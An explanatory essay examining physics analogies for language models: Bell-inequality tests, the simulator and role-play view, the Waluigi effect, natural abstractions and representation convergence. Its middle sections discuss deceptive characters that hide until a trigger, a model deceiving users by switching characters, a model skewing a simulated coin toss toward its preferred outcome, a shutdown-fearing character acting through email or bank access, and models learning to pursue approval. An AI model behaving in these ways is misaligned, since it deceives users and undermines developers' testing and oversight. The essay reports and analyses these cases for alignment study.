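Since b and b′ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore always 2 or −2. Its average over many trials, called S, must lie between −2 and 2.

The highest value arithmetic allows is 4, and pairs of entangled particles can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. Physicists find this remarkable because they can measure the particles so far apart that the choice of measurement on one side has no time to affect the result on the other.

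*Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind on the phrase "The Animal Acts". In each of four rounds, people choose the best example from four phrases, which combine two animals (horse and bear, or tiger and cat) with two sounds (growls and whinnies, or snorts and meows). An answer scores +1 if it combines the first animal with the first sound or the second animal with the second sound, and −1 otherwise. S is the sum of the average scores from three rounds minus the average from the round with horse, bear, growls and whinnies. In 2011, the answers of 81 people gave an S of 2.42.

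ChatGPT scored 2.25 when prompted to be imaginative and 3.09 without that instruction. The probabilities listed for the second prompt give about 3.5, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Gemini scored 2.12 with the first prompt and 4 with the second. Both models scored 4 when the researchers guided them through the questions in conversation. Aerts and colleagues conclude that human and artificial language independently developed the same quantum-like organisation of meaning.

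Common sense is enough to score 4. Someone who chooses the most natural phrase in each round might get "the horse whinnies", "the horse snorts", "the tiger growls" and "the cat meows". The first scores −1 and the others +1, so S is 4. A program could do this by looking up the phrases in a list. Sienicki (2026) points out in a comment on the study that a score of 4 is above the quantum limit, so it can't be a sign of stronger quantum entanglement. Sienicki adds that an experiment closer to a Bell test would use isolated copies of the model for the two sides and choose their questions at random.

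### Direct influence

In these tests, the choice of one question directly affects the answer to the other. People chose a phrase with "growls" 31% of the time when the animals were horse and bear, but 86% of the time when they were tiger and cat. This violates the assumption in Bell's algebra that the answer to one question, b, has the same value whatever the other question is.

Contextuality-by-Default is a theory meant to correct for this. It adds up how far the average answer to each question shifts when the question is paired with a different one, and subtracts the total from S. The answers count as contextual only if more than 2 remains, meaning that the context matters in some way beyond direct influence. For the 81 people, the four shifts add up to about 3.8, so S falls from 2.42 to about −1.4. ChatGPT's score falls from 2.25 to about −1.5. In *Is there contextuality in behavioral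 and social systems?*, Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) applied the theory to data including opinion polls, visual illusions and word combinations, and found no evidence of contextuality in any of them.

Aerts and colleagues reply that distance matters in physics, where a connection across space is surprising, but not in language. *Bell's Inequalities and Entanglement in Corpora of Italian Language* (Aerts, Geriente and colleagues, 2025) describes entanglement in both fields as "contextual updating". This answers the objection by weakening the claim, since nobody denies that a word's meaning depends on the words around it. A violation does show that no single set of probabilities covers all four rounds if you ignore which round it is, but a classical model that takes the round into account can cover them all.

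Other researchers have looked for contextuality that remains after the correction. *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018) reports finding it in people's choices, and says the first clear case came from an experiment based on the story of the Snow Queen. Yearsley and Halliwell (2019) responded in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences* with a classical model that explains the same data by direct influence. They argue that the correction misses some kinds of influence, and doubt that any psychological data could settle the question.

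A small program shows how the correction can miss an influence. The program reads both questions and tosses a coin to decide the first answer. It then makes the second answer the same, except for one of the four pairs of questions, where it makes it the opposite. Each answer is +1 half the time, whichever pair is asked, so there is nothing to subtract. The program therefore passes the corrected test with an S of 4, the highest possible score.

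### Tests on language models

The number of contextual cases researchers find in a language model depends heavily on their method. In *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024) tested BERT, an early language model, on almost 52 million combinations of words in which a pronoun could refer to either of two nouns. They classified 71% of the combinations as contextual using Contextuality-by-Default, but only 0.15% using another method that also allows for direct influence.

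In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose "he" or "she" for a person of unknown gender, such as a mechanic. They then added a sentence that used "his" or "her" for someone else, such as the mechanic's customer. The added sentence should have made no difference, but it often changed the choice. Depending on the model, between 19% and 52% of 180 pairs of sentences were contextual after the correction. The order of the options also mattered a lot. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, more than a quarter of the pairs were contextual when the masculine option came first, but only 3% were when the feminine option came first.

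Two studies tried to prevent direct influence by using separate copies of a model. In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) gave four agents a sentence with two ambiguous words, told each to answer as a different character, such as a surgeon or a bus driver, and compared the meanings they chose. Two runs of five trials each gave S values of 2.8 and 1.2, and the longest run, with 200 trials, gave 1.83. *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 32 models and about 32,700 trials, with ten trials for each combination of settings. S was above 2 for 577 of 1,621 combinations and reached 4 for some.

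These results are puzzling because every trial includes an answer from all four characters, whereas a physicist can make only one measurement on each particle. If the four correlations come from the same trials, Bell's algebra applies to each trial and the average cannot exceed 2 for any model. Values above 2 would then have to come from how the researchers calculated the score. If the correlations come from different trials, chance could explain much of the result, because S has an error of roughly half a point with ten trials per correlation, and every model's scores were most common near 2.

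Kang tested the QQ equality on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old surveys. The equality failed for 13 pairs, but this is weak evidence about how the model forms its answers, because for 17 of the 18 pairs the model gave one option a probability of more than 99% at most of the points where Kang measured it. A figure of 57% in a poll reflects disagreement among many people, and a single model may have nothing comparable. The results also depended on which option was labelled A and which B. For one pair from 1997, the difference between the two question orders was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 when Kang swapped the letters. None of the 18 pairs was clearly contextual.

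Aerts and colleagues also report that word frequencies in a Winnie-the-Pooh story by Gemini match the statistics of bosons, a class of quantum particles that includes photons. They rank the words from most to least common and treat the rank i as an energy. In its simplest form, their formula for how often a word appears is

N(i) = 1/(Ae^(i/B) − 1),

where A and B are constants. Sienicki shows that if A is close to 1 and i is much smaller than B, this is roughly B/i. That is Zipf's law, a pattern that linguists have known in human texts since the 1930s. A good fit is therefore no sign of a quantum mechanism.

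### What a violation would mean for AI

Language models run on ordinary chips, so a classical machine can do anything a model does in a Bell test. A violation of Bell's inequality therefore cannot show that the model has a quantum mind. It also isn't evidence that the model thinks as people do, since a list of four phrases can score higher than people did.

Agostino and colleagues go further and argue from their 2026 results that no fixed assignment of meanings to a model's internal states can fully explain how it interprets text. This would limit attempts to understand models by studying their internal parts. Even if their scores were sound, they would rule out only explanations that leave out the context. Researchers can record the whole prompt and every step of the calculation, so they can study how the same internal state leads to different answers in different contexts.

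A violation due to direct influence does matter for testing AI systems, because it means an answer is not simply a readout of a stored opinion. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, four of the five models tended to follow gender stereotypes when they saw a sentence alone, but most of these correlations disappeared when another sentence came before it. A developer who measured bias only with isolated sentences would get a poor idea of how the models behave in longer texts. Questionnaires about a model's goals could mislead developers in the same way if the model's answers depend on the previous question.

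## Language models as simulated worlds

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The essay discussed models like GPT-3, which developers had trained only to predict text. Writers on alignment had mostly expected AI systems to be agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, and GPT-3 didn't fit that description. It would write a villain's speech as readily as a hero's, and both characters disappeared when the scene changed. Janus explained this by proposing that the model is a simulator and that the characters in its text are things it simulates.

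| Physics | Language model |
|---|---|
| The laws of physics | The trained rule for predicting the next piece of text |
| The state of the world | The text so far |
| A step forward in time | Adding the next piece of text |
| Objects and people moving under the laws | Characters acting as the rule predicts |

If a language model is like the laws of physics, it has no goals of its own. The laws of physics have none, even though they govern everything people do, and people have goals. When a student fails an exam, the result measures the student's knowledge, not the laws of physics. Janus argued that a model's failure on a test likewise shows only how one character did, and that a different prompt might produce a character who passes. By the same reasoning, a model that writes out a murderer's plans doesn't want anyone dead. If this is right, developers need to worry about which characters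 appear, but not about a hidden aim behind them.

### Indifferent laws

The conclusion follows in physics because the laws apply in the same way to everything they govern. Gravity pulls on a mountaineer just as it pulls on a stone, whatever the mountaineer plans to do. A fixed rule isn't enough to support the conclusion, because a chess program is also a fixed rule that turns one position into the next, yet its moves favour one side. Anyone using the analogy therefore needs a reason to think that a language model's rule is more like gravity than like a chess program.

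Janus attributed this to how developers train the model to predict. The training program gives each prediction a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the text is about someone tossing a fair coin, a model that gives heads and tails 50% each has an average penalty of ln 2, about 0.69. A model that gives heads 90%, perhaps because heads would make a happier story, has an average penalty of ½(0.11 + 2.30), about 1.20. The average penalty is always lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, whatever the outcomes mean for the characters. The text is also already written, so the model cannot reduce its penalty by steering the story towards something easier to predict.

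This is a good argument about models trained only to predict, but it comes from the mathematics of training, not from physics. It also has limits, which janus partly acknowledged. Different rules could fit the training text equally well but give different predictions for unfamiliar text. The argument also doesn't cover later training, in which developers reward the replies they want from a particular assistant.

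### Role play without an actor

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the idea to chatbots. A developer can turn a predictor into a simple chatbot by starting the text with a description of an assistant and some sample conversation. The most likely continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say. In that sense the chatbot plays a role, though it is more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a part than an actor who has studied one.

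Their example is the game of 20 questions. If you ask a chatbot to think of an object and then question it, it need not have any object in store. Each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If you give up, ask what the object was, and then regenerate the reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects that all fit. A person who had chosen an object would always name the same one. (So would a chatbot that had recorded its choice in hidden notes.)

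Regenerating replies can also test the role-play account. When a chatbot makes up a fact, the fact should change between attempts. When it plays an honest character with outdated information, it should keep making the same mistake. A deceptive character might also repeat itself, but its story should depend on what the listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester can detect this kind of deception by playing both buyers and comparing the replies.

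Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot has no true voice behind its roles, but they don't find this very reassuring. A chatbot playing a character afraid of being shut down could still do real harm if it can send email or use a bank account. They also restrict their argument to models trained only on prediction, and warn that later training might break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters.

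### Superposition and collapse

Janus's followers often say that a model holds many characters in a "superposition" that "collapses" as the conversation rules some out. Shanahan and colleagues define a superposition as a probability distribution over characters, which involves nothing quantum. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an influential online post from 2023, also borrows the quantum term "amplitudes" for the characters' weights.

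A small example shows how much of this language is necessary. Suppose a chatbot might be playing either of two characters. One is loyal and always polite, and the other is a pretender who is polite half the time. If each starts with a probability of ½, the next reply will be polite with probability

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

Here, "collapse" means only updating the characters' probabilities by Bayes' rule. A polite reply raises the loyal character's probability to ½ ÷ ¾, or ⅔, and a rude reply lowers it to 0.

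In a real quantum superposition, amplitudes add before anyone squares them to get probabilities. The loyal character would contribute 1 to the polite outcome and 0 to the rude one. The pretender would contribute z = e^(iφ)/√2 to each, where φ is the phase between the two characters. The probability of a polite reply would then be

|1 + z|² / (|1 + z|² + ½),

which ranges from about 85% when φ is 0° to about 15% when φ is 180°. A mixture could never give 15%, because neither character is polite less than half the time. The difference is due to interference. The mega-post gives its characters no phases and updates their weights in a roughly Bayesian way, so its "amplitudes" are just probabilities.

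Ordinary updating also fits the behaviour of real models well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of how a certain character, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, would answer questions. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. Their theory has only two alternatives, the character and everything else:

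log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio).

The probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, as the formula predicts. The researchers also pushed the model towards the character by adding a vector to its activations, which shifted the curve as a change in the prior odds would. Their predictions for held-out cases correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The fit departs from textbook Bayes in one way, since each new example has to count for less than the one before. *R²A* (2026), which presents a method for giving models personas, likewise describes a model's behaviour as an ordinary weighted average over personas.

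None of this shows that a model contains a list of characters. You could replace the pretender with two characters, one who will be polite next time and one who will be rude, without changing any prediction. A commenter on the mega-post says this freedom threatens to make the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial", and compares it to the preferred basis problem in quantum mechanics, a real problem about how to divide a quantum state into parts. The comparison might suggest solutions, but it doesn't require characters to interfere.

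### The Waluigi effect

The mega-post takes its name from Waluigi, the villainous double of the video-game hero Luigi. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* points out that it makes several separate claims. The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. This is plausible because a forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people discussing them, and a full description of a hero contains most of the information needed to describe the villain.

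A stronger claim is that the bad character is an attractor, meaning that conversations slide into it and stay there. The argument is that a loyal character never acts like an exposed pretender, so one rude reply rules it out. The pretender remains possible after any number of polite replies, because it can act loyal.

Readers answered with the likelihoods used in the example above. Every polite reply doubles the odds in favour of the loyal character, so the chance of ever seeing a rude reply approaches ½, the pretender's starting share, and never exceeds it. There isn't even a slide on average. After one reply, the pretender's share falls to ⅓ with probability ¾ or jumps to 1 with probability ¼, and

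¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½.

The average stays the same for any likelihoods, provided that the model draws its replies from the same probabilities that it updates.

The claim can hold if the model's memory is limited. Suppose the model sees only the last ten replies. After ten polite ones, the pretender's share is 1/1,025 and can't fall lower. Each new reply then has a 1 in 2,050 chance of being rude, so eventually one will be. If the pretender stays rude once exposed, rude replies fill the model's memory and the loyal character never returns.

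This depends heavily on the assumptions. With a memory of 100 replies, the chance of a rude reply falls below one in 10³⁰. If the loyal character is rude once in 100 replies, and the pretender stays polite half the time even after a slip, one rude reply raises the odds of the pretender 50-fold, but six polite replies bring them back down.

The post's author conceded that the readers might be right about the mathematics, but suggested that training would already have removed the careless pretenders. The rest would behave perfectly until they met a particular trigger. Polite replies would then be no evidence against them, which is a serious worry for anyone testing a model. But the conversation would change only if someone supplied the trigger, so it would no longer be a slide.

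The post's main evidence was a collection of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again. People tend to share the strangest conversations, so the collection can't show how often the chatbot recovered.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) proves a version of the weaker claim, that bringing out a benevolent character induces an antagonistic one. It also proves that bringing out the antagonistic character and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone. Its theory combines characters by multiplying powers of their probabilities, whereas the example above averages the probabilities. The theory also describes a model at a single step, so it can't be used to predict whether a model will shift into the antagonistic character during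 a conversation or stay in it.

Measurements of conversations give little support to the stronger claim. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The averages differed mainly in how closely the role resembled the models' usual assistant character, and the researchers used this difference as a scale. They then had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature.

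The user's latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the last reply. Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If a bad character held on to the conversation, the previous position should matter a great deal. (The test isn't clean, because users' messages also depend on what came before.)

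Leaving the assistant character is also different from turning into its opposite. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all the roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers on the next turn.

### One assistant among many characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) update the simulator view for models trained as assistants. They argue that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They still sometimes compare the model to the laws of physics, but they mostly explain it by comparing it to an author who writes characters.

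Several findings favour this view:

- When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting of a conversation, it didn't write a poem. It continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a model trained only on prediction might.
- When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it supplied the goal of making paperclips. That is a cliché from stories about dangerous AI, and the developers' training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.
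- Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main differences between roles in a version of Gemma 2 that had received no assistant training. When they pushed such models towards the assistant end of the scale and had them complete "My job is to", the answers more often described therapists and consultants.
- *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect emotion from a model's activations equally well before and after assistant training.

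The last result is weaker evidence than the others, because any good predictor of human text must track emotions. Marks and colleagues also warn that researchers may recognise representations left over from the first phase of training more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look too favourable.

The view also has practical uses. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Lu and colleagues used a similar pattern to keep activations from falling below a level typical of the assistant. In two models, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous role, without reducing the models' abilities.

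But assistant training makes the rule favor some outcomes over others. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to toss a coin and set a harmless problem about dice if it lands heads, or ask for a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions that varied the tasks and the sides of the coin, the model gave much higher probabilities to the result that led to the task Claude prefers. Before assistant training, the same model typically gave each result about 50%.

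This difference from physics is critical, because a physical coin doesn't land to suit one of the people watching it. The result doesn't prove that the model has an agenda separate from the Assistant's, since the Assistant's preferences may have influenced everything the model writes. Either way, the argument from physics relied on laws that favour nobody, so it no longer shows that the model itself has no goals.

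In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask what would have the beliefs or goals in a language model, if there are any. Their leading candidates are the model as it runs in a single conversation and the character it plays, either in that conversation or across many. They favour the first over older proposals because attention carries so much information forward. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. The text is still comparable to the state of a physical world, because a computer can recalculate everything those links carry from the text and the weights. But the links make the running model a more plausible owner of goals than a law of nature would be.

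Goals could also lie in how a model chooses between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob's denial is truthful, and Alice never gets the question. The system would then deceive its users even though a tester who examined both characters would find neither of them lying.

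## Temperature and the concepts an AI will learn

If an AI system has goals, they are about things it has concepts of. Developers who want it to protect people need it to have something close to the human concept of a person. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that AI systems will probably learn such concepts anyway, for much the same reason that anyone who studies a gas ends up with the concept of temperature.

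A litre of argon at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² atoms. A complete description would need six numbers for each atom, three for its position and three for its velocity. But to predict what the gas will be like in an hour, you need only its volume V, the number of atoms N and their total energy U. The temperature and pressure follow from these:

T = 2U/(3Nk) and P = 2U/(3V),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Physicists call such quantities macroscopic variables.

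### Why three numbers are enough

The summary works only if the energy stays the same. If heat leaks out of the box, the temperature in an hour will depend on the room as well as the gas.

The atoms also have to mix. When two atoms collide, a small error in your knowledge of their paths becomes much larger. If each collision multiplies the error by 100, an error of one part in 10³⁰ makes the paths unpredictable after 15 collisions, and an atom in the gas collides billions of times a second. Some systems never mix like this. Balls of equal mass that bounce along a single line swap velocities when they collide, so every starting velocity is still there an hour later. If you knew only the total energy, you would miss most of what you could have predicted.

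Finally, the gas needs time to reach equilibrium. Just after someone removes a partition between hot and cold gas, the gas has no single temperature. Once it has settled, its temperature can be measured in any small part. A cubic millimetre holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, and the average energy of n atoms typically differs from that of the whole gas by a fraction √(2/(3n)), here about five parts in a billion. Two people with thermometers in opposite corners will therefore get the same reading.

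### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth extended this idea to concepts in general. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but you only need its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have short summaries like this, that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones.

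| Gas | World in general |
|---|---|
| Positions and velocities of the atoms | All the physical details of an object |
| Energy, volume and number of atoms | A concept such as "gear" or "tree" |
| Collisions make the other details useless | Noise between distant objects hides their other details |
| Any distant observer needs the same few quantities | Transferred conclusion: people and AI systems learn largely the same concepts |

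Wentworth thought this would "dramatically simplify" alignment. People care about trees and other people, not the quantum states of atoms, but nobody knows how to define a person in terms of atoms. If an AI system already has the concept of a person, developers could point to it without defining it.

Wentworth called the hypothesis an empirical claim and planned to test it by computing the summaries in simulated worlds and checking whether trained systems learned them. He eventually wanted to build a tool that could find the concepts in any environment, "like a thermometer for abstractions".

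### The telephone theorem

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is one of two words, and each player passes on the wrong one 10% of the time. After n players, the word is right with probability ½(1 + 0.8ⁿ), which is 90% for one player, 55% for ten and 50.6% for twenty. If every player also copies the volume of the whisper exactly, the last player still knows whether the first one was loud.

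*The Telephone Theorem*, also by Wentworth, applies this to any chain in which each message depends only on the one before. If M₀ is the original message and Mₙ is the version after n steps, their mutual information measures, in bits, how much Mₙ reveals about M₀. Mutual information can never increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and steps far along the chain lose almost no information about M₀.

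Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives the exact condition for a step to lose nothing. There must be functions such that

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

and their shared value must contain everything that either message reveals about M₀. For a gas, the messages are the states of all the atoms at successive moments, and the total energy is part of what the functions preserve.

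Information can also survive in an average. Suppose you cut a string to match another, with a random error of standard deviation σ, then copy the copy, and so on. After n rounds, the error has a standard deviation of σ√n. But if you cut two copies of every string in each round, the average length of the latest strings has a variance of σ²/2 + σ²/4 + …, which never exceeds σ². The average therefore still carries information about the first string's length, even after many rounds, when no single string is reliable.

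The theorem doesn't show that what survives is simple. A reader of the post called the mathematics "pretty tautological", because the probabilities of M₀ given Mₙ always contain all the information Mₙ carries about M₀. Listing those probabilities could take as many numbers as describing every atom. Wentworth later conceded that the expectation of a short summary came from intuitions about physics and was arguably not true in general.

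### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that isn't observed directly but that a model uses to explain observations, as a doctor uses an infection to explain a cough and a fever. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, so that her concept can be translated into his.

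Alice's latent must meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. Temperature approximately meets them when X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas.

The proof assumes that Bob's latent also mediates, so it must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Redundancy means that Alice's latent is part of what X₁ and X₂ have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, since once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's, hers would then have to be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must also be a function of X₂.

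Now suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, and X₁ and X₂ are the first and second thousand flips. If you knew the bias, the first half wouldn't help you predict the second. You can estimate the bias from either half. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the standard error of each estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 0.014, so the two estimates might be 0.69 and 0.71. With only ten flips in each half, the standard error would be about 0.14, and the estimates could easily be far apart.

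| Possible latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Nearly |
| Which side came up more often | No | Nearly |
| The exact sequence of the first 1,000 flips | Yes | No |

Wentworth and Lorell calculated how well you can predict from one half of the flips which side came up more often in the other. If every bias is equally likely, the average uncertainty left is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the flip of a fair coin. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of ½. Their theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side. But you can know the more common side without knowing whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9, so the first half would still help you predict the second.

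The bias is only approximately natural, because 1,000 flips can't reveal it exactly. The theorems allow for such errors, but their guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

### From theorems to trees

These theorems are about probability and would hold even if there were no gases. A gas is an example where physicists know why the theorems' conditions are met. The prior association links conserved energy and mixing to a short summary, and anyone who extends the conclusion to trees or people has to show that something in them plays the same role as conserved energy and mixing. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, similarly separates the claim that many systems learn similar concepts from one mathematical description of those concepts.

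The conditions are fairly plausible for "oak". You can learn a good deal about what oaks are like from any one oak, and once you know that, examining the twigs of an oak in Kent teaches you almost nothing more about the twigs of an oak in Ohio.

The analogy with temperature is harder to apply to concepts that depend on people's purposes, such as ownership. American law once held that landowners controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height, but the law changed when aeroplanes made that inconvenient. "Justice" and "human values" may also depend on instincts and customs that a different kind of learner would have no reason to share.

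The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. If an AI system predicts some observations better than people do, it may be drawing distinctions that people don't, and the theorem guarantees nothing for those observations.

### Comparing networks

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that separately trained networks come to represent things in similar ways. A network represents each input as a vector, and inputs it treats as alike get vectors that are close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike in how they arranged images.

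They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others whose vectors were closest in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then measured the share of the two lists that matched. More capable language models generally scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

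Their theoretical argument doesn't use physics. Some networks learn how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance, which is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, this number would be the same for both, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same relations. But real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and found that more detailed captions raised the scores.

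Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity favour large networks. One common measure, CKA, compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its score for two unrelated networks grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in their vectors divided by the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 40 layers, that means 960 comparisons, any of which could score highly by chance.

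To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled comparisons. The correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

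You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that networks also share larger structures. They connected all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two networks had in common. This overlap generally increased with the networks' capacity, even after correction. It weakened when they also required the lengths of the links to match. A shared link with lengths D and D′ counted as

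e^(−|ln(D/D′)|/τ).

If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 when τ is 1 but only 0.00007 when τ is 0.01, which the paper calls the moderate setting. Shared concepts probably don't require such close agreement. Two people can agree that a tiger is more like a lion than like a mouse without agreeing on how much more.

A more serious problem is that 1,024 pictures are too few to test fine distinctions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs trained on the same kind of data held steady. In a large collection, a vision model might match a car to others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to others about the same model of car. When the researchers let the neighbourhood grow to 1% of the collection,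 agreement between pictures and text also held steady. So the networks share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. These differences could matter a lot for alignment, because an AI system might agree with people about who counts as a person in nearly every case and still disagree about an embryo or a patient in a coma.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If something in a network responds to horses and to cows on dark nights, correlations alone can't show whether it represents horses or "horses or badly lit cows". Two networks could match on every test item and still have concepts that apply to different things in unusual conditions.

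### Shared features

Other researchers look for individual features, such as whether the text is about a nationality. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe a language model's activations using a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. According to a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, two dictionaries can differ even when trained on the same data, so the results have been less tidy than the hypothesis might suggest.

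Different models can nevertheless share a dictionary. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one for four small language models from different families. It accounted for 80.3% of the variation in their activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. The training rewarded features of one model that could help reconstruct another's activations, so the result does not show that each model would have arrived at the shared dictionary alone.

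*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) includes a test on OLMo, a model that was not used to train the dictionary. Each model's activations, once converted to a common format, switched on 32 features. For the same text, any two of the four original models shared about 24 of those features, and OLMo shared about as many with each of them.

All these language models learned from human writing, which already divides the world into human concepts. The results can't show whether the models converge because of the structure of the world or because they imitate the same authors. A fairer test would use a learner with different senses and no human text. The distinction may not matter much to developers while AI systems learn mostly from people, but in that case the hope for alignment depends on the training data, not on anything like the physics of a gas.

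### Having a concept without caring about it

An AI system may have exactly the human concept of a person and still not care what happens to people, just as two people can agree on the temperature of a room and disagree about where to set the thermostat. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about whether Alice's concept has a translation into Bob's, and it does not cover what Bob wants.

In current language models, behaviour can change greatly without a matching change in understanding. The models that Orgad and colleagues altered gave far fewer harmful answers but could still explain why a request was harmful.

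Shared concepts could still make alignment easier, because developers might be able to find the right one inside a network and train the system to act on it. But they would have to distinguish it from similar ones. For example, "what is good for people" and "what people approve of" could both be natural concepts. If developers reward the answers that people approve of, those answers will also be good for people only when people judge well, so a system that understood both concepts could learn to pursue approval.

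## Phase transitions in trained networks

Water changes very little as it cools from 20°C to 1°C, but at 0°C it turns to ice. Physicists call a sudden change like this a phase transition. AI researchers use the same term when a neural network suddenly improves or starts to behave differently. Some people who write about alignment worry that an AI system's goals could also change suddenly, with no warning from tests on weaker models.

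### Why a sharp transition needs an infinite system

The control parameter is the quantity that someone varies, here the temperature. An order parameter is a quantity that shows which phase the system is in. For iron, it is the magnetization, which is zero above about 770°C and grows steadily from zero as the iron cools below that, so the transition is continuous. Boiling is a first-order transition because the density jumps from one value to another.

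Strictly speaking, a finite magnet can't have a sharp transition. Its magnetization is an average over all the arrangements of its spins, each weighted by e^(−E/kT), where E is the arrangement's energy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Every weight changes smoothly with temperature, so an average over a finite number of arrangements does too.

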